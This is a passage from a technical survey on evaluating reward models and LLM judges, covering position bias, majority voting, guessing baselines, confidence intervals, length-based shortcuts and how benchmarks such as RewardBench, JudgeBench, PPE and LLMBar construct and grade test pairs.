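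### Majority votes and label probabilities

Judges that write out their reasoning can reach different verdicts on the same input, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a judge repeated its verdict more than 95% of the time with this randomness off, but as little as 70% of the time with it set to a common level. The usual remedy, which Xu and colleagues describe, is to sample several judgements and take a majority vote.

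Suppose the judge has a 70% chance of picking the better response each time and the samples are independent. The majority of three samples is then right with probability

3 × 0.7² − 2 × 0.7³ = 0.784.

On a pair where the judge has only a 40% chance of giving the correct verdict, the vote lowers that chance to 35%. Voting makes the final verdict more likely to be the one the judge gives most often, so overall accuracy rises if that verdict is correct on most of the pairs where the judge's verdicts vary.

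Majority voting also strengthens a judge's position bias. Suppose the judge picks the first response 70% of the time, regardless of content. With one sample per order, it is right in both orders with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 21%. With a majority of three votes per order, this falls to 0.784 × 0.216 = 17%, while the order-averaged accuracy stays at 50%. The evaluator has to split the votes evenly between the two orders to offset the bias.

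Another method takes the verdict from token probabilities. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) restricts the judge to a single token, "A" or "B", and records the probability of each. This avoids unreadable text and makes exact ties rare, but prevents the judge from writing out its reasoning. Many commercial providers don't reveal token probabilities, so Li and colleagues asked the chat models in their comparison to state probabilities in the answer.

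With probabilities from both orders, the evaluator can average them before deciding:

P(A better) = ½ × [P(A better, with A first) + P(A better, with A second)].

Suppose the judge gives the six-minute egg answer a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. Taken separately, the two verdicts contradict each other, so the judge earns half a point under order averaging and nothing under the both-orders rule. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.65, so the combined verdict is right and earns a full point. This works well if the judge is more confident when it is right. For JEV, averaging the probabilities raised accuracy on 270 JudgeBench pairs from 79.3% to 81.3%, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

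Xu and colleagues use the same average as a reward for training a policy model. The average gives two identical responses exactly 0.5 each, whatever the judge's position bias. They also reduce the bias itself by training the judge on every pair in both orders and penalising it when the two probabilities are inconsistent.

### Do both families belong in one ranking?

A developer choosing between a classifier and a generative judge as a reward model needs a ranking that includes both. Both types are tested on which response is better, using the same pairs and labels. Huang and colleagues therefore rank general chat models, specially trained generative judges and classifiers together, and Malik and colleagues put both types in one table.

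The main objection is that the two families are often scored under different rules. A classifier scores each response separately, so swapping their order can't change its verdict, and its both-orders accuracy equals its order-averaged accuracy. Suppose a classifier and a generative judge both identify the better response on 80% of pairs and can't tell which is better on the rest. The classifier still scores one response higher on those pairs and is right about half the time by chance, so its accuracy is about 90%. If the generative judge picks by position on those pairs, it is wrong in one of the two orders each time, so its accuracy under the both-orders rule is 80%.

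This seems to have happened on JudgeBench. Tan and colleagues concluded that classifiers generally did better than generative judges. They tested one of each from the developer Skywork, both built on Llama 3.1 8B, and the classifier scored 62.3% while the generative judge scored 53.4%. But the generative judge reversed its verdict on 18.9% of pairs when the responses were swapped, and it declared no ties, so its accuracy averaged over both orders is 62.9%, which eliminates the classifier's nine-point lead.

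Order-averaged accuracy, with half credit for ties, is the fairer basis for a shared ranking. The both-orders rule penalizes a judge for flipping but gives full credit for the classifier's lucky guesses, which are no more reliable than the flips. Flipping still matters to a developer who can run the judge only once per pair, so the ranking should also include the flip rate.

Other differences are harder to remove. A chat model's result depends on its template, while a classifier needs none. Huang and colleagues gave all general chat models the same template and used the specially trained judges' own templates, which is sensible but may favour models trained on a matching format. Li and colleagues put the cost of 1,000 judgements at about $12 for GPT-6 Astra and about 4 cents for JEV. The table of accuracies doesn't show whether the extra accuracy is worth the price.

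To choose the best of 16 responses, a classifier runs 16 times, while a judge that compares every pair in both orders runs 240 times. A knockout tournament cuts this to 30 runs, but a single wrong verdict can then eliminate the best response.

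## What would a model score by guessing or by following a simple rule?

A reward model whose preferences carry no information about the labels gets about 50% of pairs right on a two-way test, whatever the prompts are about. This is true of a model that picks at random, and of one that always prefers the response with more vowels, provided that vowel count is unrelated to quality. A score of 0% would be as informative as 100%, because reversing every preference would make every choice correct.

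### Measuring from 50%

The simplest correction for guessing is to write accuracy as a fraction p and compute 2p − 1. This gives 0 for guessing, 1 for a model that is always right and −1 for one that is always wrong. An accuracy of 75% becomes 0.5, halfway between guessing and perfect accuracy, and a rise from 55% to 60% doubles the score from 0.1 to 0.2.

The formula also follows from supposing that a model always chooses the better response on a share k of the pairs and guesses on the rest. It gets half of its guesses right, so its accuracy is p = k + (1 − k)/2, which rearranges to k = 2p − 1. For a model with 60% accuracy, k is 0.2, so it would be guessing on four pairs in five.

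Psychologists have long given people the same kind of test, under the name two-alternative forced choice. A listener hears two bursts of noise, one of which contains a faint tone, and has to say which one it was. Signal detection theory, the standard account of such experiments, assumes that each burst produces an impression whose strength varies from trial to trial along a bell curve. The tone raises the average strength by d′ standard deviations, and the listener picks the burst that made the stronger impression. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

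p = Φ(d′/√2), so d′ = √2 × Φ⁻¹(p).

The formula describes a classifier reward model if scores take the place of impressions. An accuracy of 50% corresponds to a d′ of 0, 75% to 0.95, 90% to 1.81 and 99% to 3.29. Perfect accuracy would need an infinite d′, so 75% isn't halfway between guessing and perfect accuracy on this scale, and going from 90% to 99% is a bigger step than going from 50% to 75%. The know-or-guess and bell-curve readings predict different results on tests with more than two responses, and the results of such tests fit the bell-curve reading better.

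### How much of a score is luck?

A benchmark contains only some of the pairs its makers could have collected. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger imagined supply, because a developer cares about the skill and not about those particular questions. For right-or-wrong answers to n independent questions,

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n),

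and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. Near 50%, that is ±8.6 points for 129 pairs and ±2.5 points for 1,500. Halving the interval takes four times as many pairs.

A classifier returns the same scores every time, which can make its accuracy look more certain than it is. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Even if both models always repeated their answers, another 100 questions could easily reverse their order.

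Generative judges add a second source of noise, because their verdicts can change between runs. Averaging several runs reduces this noise. In an example from Miller where difficulty is spread evenly, two runs per question cut the total variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Turning off the judge's randomness leaves the total variance in that example unchanged, and extra runs then can't reduce it. This is because a judge that was right 70% of the time on a pair may now always be right on it, and one that was right 30% of the time may always be wrong.

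The formula for the standard error also assumes that the questions are independent, and pairs that share a prompt usually aren't. A reward model that can't tell quantum superposition from entanglement will probably get several of the comparisons about Schrödinger's cat wrong together. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error,

clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)),

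where SE is the ordinary standard error, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions i and j from the same group. If the answers within a group tend to be right or wrong together, the sum is positive and the error grows. On DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, the clustered error was three times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, with about three questions per passage, it was only a tenth larger. Another solution is to resample whole questions with all their variants, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does for paraphrases. That paper also cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

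The margin of error on a reward model's accuracy can depend heavily on whether related comparisons are counted as independent. Zhou and Li built *RMGAP* from 1,097 sets of four responses, each of which yields 36 comparisons, for a total of 39,492. For a model with 70% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is ±0.5 points if every comparison is treated as independent and ±2.7 points if each set is treated as a single observation. The right figure is probably between the two.

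### Is 46.6% worse than guessing?

Liu and colleagues reported that Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the highest overall average on RM-Bench, scored only 46.6% on the hard pairs, in which the wrong response has the more attractive style. They described this as falling short of random guessing. The figure is an unweighted average over four domains, so its standard error is

¼ × √(Σ p(1 − p)/n),

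with one term per domain. RM-Bench has 129 chat prompts, 441 on safety, 529 on maths and 228 on code. Counting each prompt once gives an interval of about ±3.1 points, from 43.5% to 49.7%, so the score is only just below chance. Nearly half of the variance comes from the 129 chat prompts. Each prompt contributes three hard comparisons, and treating those as independent would shrink the interval to ±1.8 and make the result look more decisive than it is.

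The separate domains give a much clearer result.

| Domain | Accuracy on hard pairs (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 33.9 | ±8.2 |
| Maths | 28.4 | ±3.8 |
| Code | 30.7 | ±6.0 |
| Safety | 93.4 | ±2.6 |

The model did far worse than guessing in three domains and very well in the fourth, and the average landed near 50% by coincidence, so "slightly worse than chance" doesn't accurately describe its performance in any domain. Using these domain scores in the formula narrows the interval for the average to ±2.8. The interval may be a little narrower still, because Liu and colleagues report 129 chat prompts in one place and 183 in another, and the published chat scores fit 183 (33.88% is 186 out of 549 comparisons).

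### Comparing two models on the same pairs

Suppose model A gets 80% of 1,500 pairs right and model B gets 78% of the same pairs right. Only the pairs that one model got right and the other got wrong help show which model is more accurate. If each model had judged a separate set of 1,500 pairs, the gap would need to be 2.9 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

If the models disagree on 120 pairs, A must be right on 75 of them and B on 45. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. If they disagree on 450 pairs, the same two-point gap means a split of 240 to 210, and a split at least that uneven happens by chance quite often. So whether the gap is convincing evidence that A is better depends on how often the models disagree.

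Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with accuracy near 50% would have to differ by 11 percentage points to be told apart if they were tested on separate questions. Comparing them question by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

A paired test needs each model's result on every pair, but leaderboards often publish only totals. For such cases, Wang offers a rule of thumb, based on comparisons of many language models, that the standard error of the gap between two models is about as large as that of one model's score. Nobody seems to have checked the rule on reward models, but it is a rough guide to reading a leaderboard. On RewardBench 2, the highest score that Malik and colleagues published in 2025 was 77.2%, and under the rule a gap must be about 2.2 points to be significant. The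 next seven models all scored at least 75.3%, so the benchmark doesn't clearly separate the top eight.

If twenty equally good models are all compared with one another, about nine or ten of the 190 comparisons will show a significant difference at the 5% level by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, corrects for this by counting every comparison, including those a researcher might not have reported. It also estimates how many questions a benchmark needs. Under the usual approximation, a benchmark needs about 1,600 response pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gap in accuracy if the two models disagree on 8% of the pairs, and about 5,900 if they disagree on 30%.

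### Scores well below 50%

Some low scores come only from the rules for scoring ties and order-dependent verdicts. But neither luck nor ties can explain a classifier's score of 30% on several hundred pairs. The model must be responding to something that correlates with the labels in the wrong direction.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested a rule that prefers the longer response. They named it NaiveVerbosityModel and ran it on their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). One part of PPE pairs a correct response with an incorrect one from the same language model, on questions whose answers a program can check. The length rule scored 0.48 on general knowledge, 0.50 on maths, 0.48 on graduate-level science and 0.52 on following instructions, all close to guessing. On MBPP-Plus, a set of Python problems, it scored 0.31. Its average over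 the five was 0.46, which obscures the low score on MBPP-Plus.

Longer answers to the Python problems were evidently wrong more often than shorter ones, so a rule that always preferred the shorter answer would have scored about 0.69. Of the fifteen reward models and chat-model judges in the same comparison, only Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B scored higher, at 0.74. InternLM2-7B-Reward scored 0.44 and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward 0.49, possibly in part because they favor long answers.

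An accuracy of 0.65 on these Python pairs is therefore no evidence that a reward model can read Python. Brevity is still not a good way to judge code, because choosing the direction of the rule after seeing the results is a form of cheating, and the reversed rule would average only 0.54 over all five sets.

PPE also contains 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two anonymous responses. The opposite rule, preferring the longer response, matched 59.8% of these users' votes, a higher score than five of the reward models got. A score on this test is therefore useful only if it is above about 60%. The best result, from an ensemble of chat-model judges, was 68.6%, less than nine points above the length rule.

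*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) helps to explain why the rule does so well on votes. It found that length was more strongly associated with people's ratings than any other feature of the response, even after adjusting for the prompt and the model that wrote the response. Ratings were 5.6 points higher for each standard deviation increase in length, compared with 1.9 points for the same increase in lists and headings. People may like length for its own sake, or longer answers may have tended to contain more of what they wanted.

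A reward model can have about the same overall accuracy as the length rule but be right on different votes. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward agreed with 59.3% of the votes, slightly fewer than the length rule. But where the shorter response had won, it was right 62.7% of the time, the best result of all, compared with 6.1% for the length rule. Starling-RM-34B did better than both overall, with 62.9%, but scored 39.2% where the shorter response had won, so length probably accounts for a good part of its overall accuracy.

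Frick and colleagues also used each reward model's preferences to rank the 20 language models that had written the responses. The ranking from Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B correlated at 0.95 with the ranking from people's votes, although its pairwise accuracy was the lowest, at 56.6%. The length rule's ranking correlated at only 0.34. Random errors largely cancel over thousands of votes, but the length rule repeats the same error whenever a wordy model appears.

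Training a reward model not to favor a cue, such as length, can make it favor the opposite. In one experiment, *Patterning in Practice* (2026) retrained a reward model with less weight on training pairs in which the longer response was better and more weight on the others. The new model scored 72.0% on RM-Bench's hard pairs. On the easy pairs, where the right response has the more attractive style, its accuracy fell by 41 points to 46.3% because it now favored shorter responses.

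### Rules that never look at the prompt

The length rule is one of many that use only the responses. A more general test is to hide the prompt from a judge and measure how often it still picks the chosen response. Any accuracy above 50% comes from the responses alone. Few such results have been published for reward models, but a benchmark's design sometimes shows what a rule that ignores the prompt would score.

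Safety pairs are the clearest case, because one response often refuses and the other helps. RM-Bench includes 284 harmful requests, where refusing is right, and 157 harmless requests that only sound alarming, where helping is right. A model that always preferred the refusal would be correct on all of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. That is 64% of the 441 prompts, but RM-Bench weights the two groups equally, so the model would score 50%.

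Some models come close to following such a rule. On pairs in which both responses have the same style, stablelm-2-12b-chat was right on 99.1% of the harmful requests and 38.2% of the harmless ones, so it preferred the refusal most of the time in both groups. A DPO model that Ai2 trained on Chatbot Arena data leaned the other way, scoring 29.8% on the harmful requests and 94.3% on the harmless ones. Taken alone, their averages of 68.6% and 62.0% would suggest modest skill at judging safety.

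RewardBench 2 offers less protection against simple rules. Malik and colleagues describe its safety items as one correct refusal and three responses that comply. If that holds throughout, a model that always prefers refusals would score close to 100% without reading the prompts. Leading reward models score above 90% on safety, but those scores don't show whether the models can tell when a refusal is called for.

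Ties aside, any rule that ignores the prompt must score 50% on *RMGAP*. Each response in a set of four is the chosen one for some of the prompts and a rejected one for the others. If a rule always prefers response A to response B, it is right on the prompts written for A and wrong equally often on those written for B. So a preference for long or formal answers can't explain why Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored below 50% when it graded responses separately, and frequent ties are the likelier reason.

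### One correct response among four

In most of RewardBench 2, the reward model has to find one correct response among four, so guessing earns 25%. Malik and colleagues chose this format to leave more room for improvement above the baseline and to make scores near the baseline more reliable. The correction for guessing among c responses is

(accuracy − 1/c) / (1 − 1/c),

which reduces to 2p − 1 when c is 2. For a model that guesses, the variance of the corrected score is 1/(c − 1) divided by the number of prompts. A four-way test therefore needs only a third as many prompts as a two-way test to establish, with the same precision, that a model is near the bottom of the scale.

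A score that would be poor on a two-way test can still be above chance here, because guessing scores 25%. QRM-Gemma-2-27B, which came second on the 2025 leaderboard, scored 37.2% on following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. That is 16% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. With 160 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 45%, so it excludes the 25% expected from guessing.

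The Ties subset has a different baseline: random scores would put three correct answers above three wrong ones only one time in 20.

It is tempting to convert a two-way accuracy p into a four-way one by cubing it, because the chosen response has to beat three others. At p = 0.5 this gives 12.5%, when guessing really earns 25%. Cubing assumes that the three comparisons are independent, but all of them involve the same chosen response. If its random score has already beaten one rival, it is probably a high score, and its chance against the second is 2/3. After two wins, its chance against the third is 3/4. The product is

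1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4.

Two-way accuracy alone doesn't determine four-way accuracy. Suppose there are three comparisons per prompt and a model gets 70% of all comparisons right. If it gets all three wrong on some prompts and none wrong on the rest, its four-way accuracy is also 70%. If it never gets more than one wrong per prompt, 90% of the prompts have an error and its four-way accuracy is 10%.

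Real results are closer to what the bell curve predicts. On *RMGAP*, where both formats use the same responses, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored 69.97% two-way and 49.16% four-way. Based on the two-way score, the bell-curve model predicts a four-way score of 47%, while cubing the two-way score gives 34%. If the reward model either knew the answer or guessed, it would know the answer 40% of the time and guess among four responses the rest of the time, for a four-way score of 55%.

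*PRMB*, the benchmark of replies to therapy clients, also has both formats. Zhou and colleagues call the second format "Best-of-4", but they describe each item as one winner and four losers, so there are five responses and guessing would score 20%. The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of their sixteen models and for random guessing. The last two columns are predictions from the two-way score.

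| Model | Two-way | Five-way | Fourth power of two-way | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 86.5 | 67.0 | 55.9 | 67 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 83.7 | 62.7 | 49.0 | 62 |
| deepseek-v3.2-exp | 78.0 | 73.4 | 36.9 | 52 |
| internlm2-1.8b-reward | 70.5 | 39.5 | 24.7 | 42 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 65.1 | 40.0 | 18.0 | 35 |
| Guessing | 50.0 | 20.0 | 6.3 | 20 |

Across all sixteen models, accuracy averaged 23 points lower in the five-way format. A model that guesses loses 30 points in moving from two responses to five, and for most of the models in the table the drop is about what the bell curve predicts. The size of the drop is therefore weak evidence that the five-way format reveals a problem two-way tests miss, though Zhou and colleagues take it as a sign that two-way tests may overestimate how well reward models match counsellors' preferences.

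The exception is DeepSeek's model, which came ninth on the two-way test but first on the five-way test, where it scored 21 points above the prediction. The two tests use different prompts and rejected responses, which may explain some of the gap. DeepSeek's model was also given all five responses at once, but so was gpt-4o-mini, which scored almost no higher than predicted.

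## Where do the test pairs come from, and how are they made harder?

One response in a test pair can be labeled better because a person picked it, because it passed a check, or because somebody deliberately made the other one worse. Many benchmarks mix these criteria, so "preferred" can mean different things in two columns of the same results table.

### What "preferred" means

The votes in PPE come from Chatbot Arena. Frick and colleagues drew 50,000 of them so that 20 well-known language models appeared equally often. They then removed duplicates, personal information and harmful conversations, and kept a random sample of 16,038 votes from 6,120 people. Just over half of the conversations are in English, and the set covers more than 120 languages. The accuracy calculation excludes votes for a tie. The preferred response in each pair is the one that a single user liked better, for whatever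 reason.

Another user might have preferred the other response. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, cite annotator agreement rates of 66% and 63% for two earlier sets of comparisons, where random answers would agree 50% of the time. They threw out one pair whose prompt asked for any question with a yes-or-no answer. The responses were "Did you have lunch today?" and "Did you attend the meeting?", and the annotator had preferred the first.

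Some responses can be checked by a program, for example by running unit tests on code. The preferred response is then the one that passes, even if it is clumsy, so the choice isn't a matter of taste. But Tan and colleagues found that their checker had rejected some correct answers over minor formatting, which would have let a judge spot the "wrong" response by its layout. They had GPT-4o-mini grade each answer regardless of format, and dropped the responses on which it disagreed with the checker.

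The third source is construction. Somebody makes a worse response by inserting a bug, asking a language model for a bad answer, or borrowing a response to a different prompt, and the other response is labeled as preferred. Nobody has to judge the two responses to know the label, but the flaw must be real and not too obvious, which is hard to arrange. When Zeng and colleagues asked GPT-4 for answers that looked right but were unhelpful, most came out either correct or plainly bad. For example, GPT-4 explained why 4/16 equals 1/4 by saying that the number 4 was playing hide and seek in the fraction.

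A response can also be better in one respect and worse in another. Tan and colleagues rank following the instruction first, correctness second and style last. If the question is what the capital of Spain is, this ranking makes "Barcelona" a better reply than "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't attempt an answer. Voters on Chatbot Arena don't follow a set ranking.

### One question, easy and hard

One prompt in LLMBar, a benchmark built by Zeng and colleagues, is to find the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. An easy test pair might contain a clear worked solution with the correct answer, 96, and a garbled reply from a weak model. Almost any reward model that scores good writing higher would choose correctly.

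In the LLMBar pair, the chosen response is just "96". The rejected response fluently explains that a cube with side s has a surface area of 6s² but never gives a number. A reward model that scores full, well-written answers higher would get the easy pair right and this one wrong.

The pair could also be hard because both responses are equally well written. Suppose both are worked solutions of the same length, and both find that one face of the cube has an area of 16, but one multiplies this by six and the other by four, forgetting the top and bottom. The reward model then has to follow the arithmetic to choose the better response.

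### Strong models against weak ones

The simplest way to get a pair whose label is probably correct is to take responses from two models of very different ability. For RewardBench's easiest chat pairs, Lambert and colleagues paired responses from GPT-4 Turbo with responses from Alpaca 7B. The models' win rates were 97.7% and 26.5% on AlpacaEval, a leaderboard that measures how often a model's responses beat those of a reference model. A harder subset uses models with closer win rates, 95.0% and 50.0%. Other pairs are based on the scores GPT-4 gave to responses on MT-Bench. They match a 10 with a 1, a 9 with a score from 2 to 5, or, in the hard version, a 7 or 8 with a 5 or 6.

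The weakness of this method is that a reward model can choose correctly by recognising which model wrote each response. In the easiest subset, GPT-4 Turbo wrote every chosen response and Alpaca wrote every rejected one, so recognising GPT-4's style is enough. Lambert and colleagues also found that the lowest-rated MT-Bench responses were often gibberish or repetition. In one subset they removed the length cue by picking two models whose responses averaged 1,790 and 1,774 characters, but the responses could still differ in vocabulary and layout. Eighteen of the twenty leading open models scored above 90% on these chat pairs in 2024.

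The choice of which models write the responses can also bias a comparison between reward models. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank the responses of eight language models to 977 prompts. Each reward model tended to rank responses from its own base model's family somewhat higher than other reward models did. A benchmark whose chosen responses all came from one family would therefore favour reward models built on that family. Malik and colleagues drew the responses for RewardBench 2 from a pool of 20 models.

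### Two responses from one model

When the same model writes both responses, a reward model can't choose between them based on which model wrote each one. Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench from such pairs. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times each, dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong, and paired a right answer with a wrong one for each remaining question. They expected that a model that answers a question correctly only some of the time would also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Of the 350 pairs, 154 cover general knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 mathematics and 42 coding.

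They tested the theory by having models solve the questions as well as judge the pairs. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly. These totals are close partly by luck, because guessing earns about 25% under the rule they used to score the judging. The gap was larger in mathematics, where GPT-4o judged much better than it solved (75.0% against 58.9%). In coding it judged much worse than it solved (59.5% against 73.8%), so it was apparently better at writing a working program than at telling which of two programs was broken.

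This method puts a model at a disadvantage when judging pairs it wrote. To measure the effect, Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers.

| Judge | Accuracy on GPT-4o's pairs (%) | Accuracy on Claude's pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6 | 53.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3 | 44.8 |

Claude's pairs were harder for both judges, but the difference was much larger for Claude. If the effects of harder pairs and of judging one's own pairs add up, Claude's pairs are about 11 points harder for every judge, and judging its own pairs lowers a judge's score by about 8 points, give or take five or six. On the original benchmark, only GPT-4o judges its own pairs, so it probably ranks too low.

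For the correctness half of PPE, Frick and colleagues took prompts from five existing benchmarks and had four small or mid-priced models from 2024 each write 32 responses to every prompt. They discarded most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of a model's responses were right (fewer than 4 or more than 28 of the 32). A prompt that a model almost always gets right is too easy, and if it almost never does, its few right answers may be lucky guesses at a multiple-choice letter, supported by nonsensical reasoning. From each of the 2,555 remaining prompts, they drew five pairs, each with one right and one wrong response.

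Two responses from the same model can still differ in style, since a model may write at greater length when it is uncertain. In PPE's Python problems, for example, the longer program was usually the wrong one.

For RewardBench 2's subset on precise instructions, Malik and colleagues took all the responses to a prompt from one model for a different reason, which was to keep their general quality about equal. Otherwise, a strong model might ignore a request to avoid the letter u while a weak model obeyed it with a poor answer, and it wouldn't be clear which response was better. The researchers also removed the most restrictive constraints, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, because obeying them spoiled the response.

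### A good answer to a different question

The cube pair is one of 134 that Zeng and colleagues call Neighbor. For each instruction, they searched the same dataset for the most similar one that still differed enough to need another answer. For the cube pair, this was a question about how to calculate a cube's surface area in general. A small model, LLaMA-7B, usually wrote the chosen response, while a stronger model or a person wrote the rejected one as an answer to the similar instruction, so the rejected response tends to be more polished.

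Three smaller groups complete the adversarial part of LLMBar. For 92 pairs, GPT-4 altered the instruction, for instance by asking for the meaning of "bigger fish to fry" instead of "smaller fish to fry". For another 47, GPT-4 wrote an unhelpful response to the original instruction, and the researchers wrote the last 46 pairs by hand. Another 100 pairs, called Natural, come from existing preference data. The researchers removed or rewrote every pair that didn't have an objectively better response. As a check, they gave 80 pairs to colleagues who hadn't worked on them. Two people judged each pair, and they agreed on 94% of the pairs.

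Two reward models from Stanford's AlpacaFarm project scored 68% and 70% on the Natural pairs but only 31% and 38% on the adversarial ones. GPT-4's accuracy with the simplest template fell from 93.5% to 73.1%.

Pairs in the Neighbor group reverse the style cue found in strong-against-weak pairs. The plainer response is usually right by design, so a reward model can do well by penalizing polish. Starling-RM-34B scored 96.9% on RewardBench's chat pairs and 31.3% on Neighbor, while Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scored 57.3% and 83.6%. Qwen's figures are less certain because of the doubts about its reference model, but the contrast is what one would expect if Starling favored polished responses and Qwen favored plainer ones.

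Lambert and colleagues put all 419 LLMBar pairs into RewardBench's Chat Hard category. For the Focus subset of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues reused the idea with new prompts. They had a language model alter each prompt slightly, collected three responses to altered versions, and paired them with one response to the original. Both kinds of response came from the same pool of eight models, which removes the built-in advantage of using a weaker model to write one kind.

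Focus is fairly easy for reward models trained on the right data. In the 2025 results, an 8-billion-parameter classifier had the best score, 97.6%, while GPT-4.1 scored 73.4%. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same starting point on two sets of preference data. The one trained on Ai2's own data scored 71.3% on Focus, and the one trained on a Skywork collection, curated to improve scores on existing benchmarks, scored 93.7%. Perhaps the Skywork pairs contain more traps of this kind.

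In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li removed the style cue altogether by writing a separate prompt to suit each response. In one example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery is the right answer to a request for a precise legal definition, and a chatty explanation is right for a safety workshop with teenagers.

### Small errors in similar answers

RewardBench's code pairs set a working program against a copy with a bug, and the two are so alike that length and style can hardly matter. The maths pairs in the same category are much less closely matched. The chosen response is a reference solution written by a person and the rejected one is a wrong solution by a version of GPT-4, so a reward model could succeed by telling human writing from machine writing. Tan and colleagues also suspected that scores on these reasoning pairs, which had reached 97%, were inflated because many developers train reward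 models on PRM800K, the dataset behind the maths pairs.

Asking a model to make an error is quicker than finding natural errors, but the resulting pairs are easier. For RewardBench 2's Factuality subset, Malik and colleagues collected both natural wrong answers and answers from models told to make subtle factual mistakes. Reward models found the pairs hardest when all the rejected responses were natural. The researchers still used both kinds, 213 natural responses and 269 prompted ones, because natural errors alone gave them too few prompts. Frick and colleagues had already objected in 2024 that artificial mistakes bias a benchmark towards particular kinds of error. A model told to make a mistake may change only a date or a name, whereas a natural mistake may affect the whole answer, but nobody seems to have compared the two in detail.

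### Sorting pairs after the fact

The remaining ways of grading difficulty group the existing pairs without changing them. One is to group them by how strongly the annotators preferred the chosen response. *Llama 2* reports the percentage accuracy for each of these groups.

| Annotator's rating of the chosen response | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs | Safety model on safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
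| Significantly better | 80.7 | 94.3 |
| Better | 67.5 | 76.3 |
| Slightly better | 60.9 | 65.7 |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7 | 55.3 |

Accuracy falls at every step, but the low accuracy in the bottom row doesn't show that the reward models lack skill. Annotators also agreed with one another less when the responses were similar, so many of those pairs may have no better response. To get clearer labels, Lambert and colleagues kept only the pairs from one of the older test sets whose ratings were far apart. This grading also doesn't control for other differences between the responses, such as length, so a "significantly better" response may simply be longer.

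Evaluators can instead measure difficulty by running many models and counting how many get each pair wrong. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, refines this by estimating every candidate's ability and every question's difficulty together. Its simplest form is the Bradley-Terry formula with the test pair as the model's opponent, so the chance of a right answer depends on the model's ability minus the pair's difficulty. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, fitted an item response model to the results of 114 models on seven benchmarks, mainly to find wrong labels that newer benchmarks had copied from older ones.

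Selecting the pairs that models get wrong requires no theory of what makes a pair hard, but the selection depends on which models are used. Zeng and colleagues chose their adversarial pairs this way. They collected eight verdicts on each candidate pair from ChatGPT, using four templates and both response orders, and discarded the pair if most verdicts were right. ChatGPT's later score of 32% on the adversarial pairs is therefore partly a result of how they were selected. Models also get some pairs wrong by chance. If five judges guess at random on 1,000 pairs, all five will miss about 31, and those 31 are no harder than the rest.

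Selecting pairs that judges fail also picks up some with wrong labels, as *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) documents for image benchmarks. In the cube pair, for example, LLaMA-7B had originally answered 144, and the pair passed the ChatGPT filter with that wrong answer marked as better. The judges that preferred the general formula had good reason to. Zeng and colleagues noticed the error when they read the pair and changed the answer to 96.

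### What RewardBench and RewardBench 2 contain

RewardBench's four main categories combine several of these methods.

| Category | Pairs | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Strong against weak models (290); wide gaps in GPT-4's ratings (68) |
| Chat Hard | 456 | LLMBar (419); narrow gaps in GPT-4's ratings (37) |
| Safety | 740 | Refusal or harmless reply better than a harmful one (490); helpful reply better than a refusal (250) |
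| Reasoning | 1,431 | Working against buggy programs in six languages (984); human against wrong machine solutions in maths (447) |

People read the chat pairs and threw out about a tenth of the MT-Bench material. They were told not to skip a pair just because the choice was hard. A label could pass this check even if the chosen response was wrong, as long as the rejected one was worse. In one published example, the prompt asks how often certain words occur in a paragraph. "Amazon" occurs seven times, but the chosen response counts two and the rejected response counts one.

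The safety pairs needed harmful text, which most models wouldn't write, so Lambert and colleagues got much of it from a version of Mistral 7B without safety training. For harmless prompts that only sound dangerous, the rejected response has to be a refusal. When no model refused, they inserted the sentence "Sorry, but I can't assist with that." A reward model that gives this stock phrase a low score gets those pairs right without taking the request into account.

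RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six subsets. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions that people asked chatbots. Most other benchmarks, including JudgeBench and the correctness half of PPE, reuse prompts from published tests, which developers may have trained their models on.

| Subset | Prompts | Rejected responses | Check on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Contain natural or prompted errors | Two language models had to agree |
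| Precise instruction following | 160 | Break a stated constraint | A program tests the constraint |
| Math | 183 | Reach a wrong answer | Majority vote among model answers, then people read every item |
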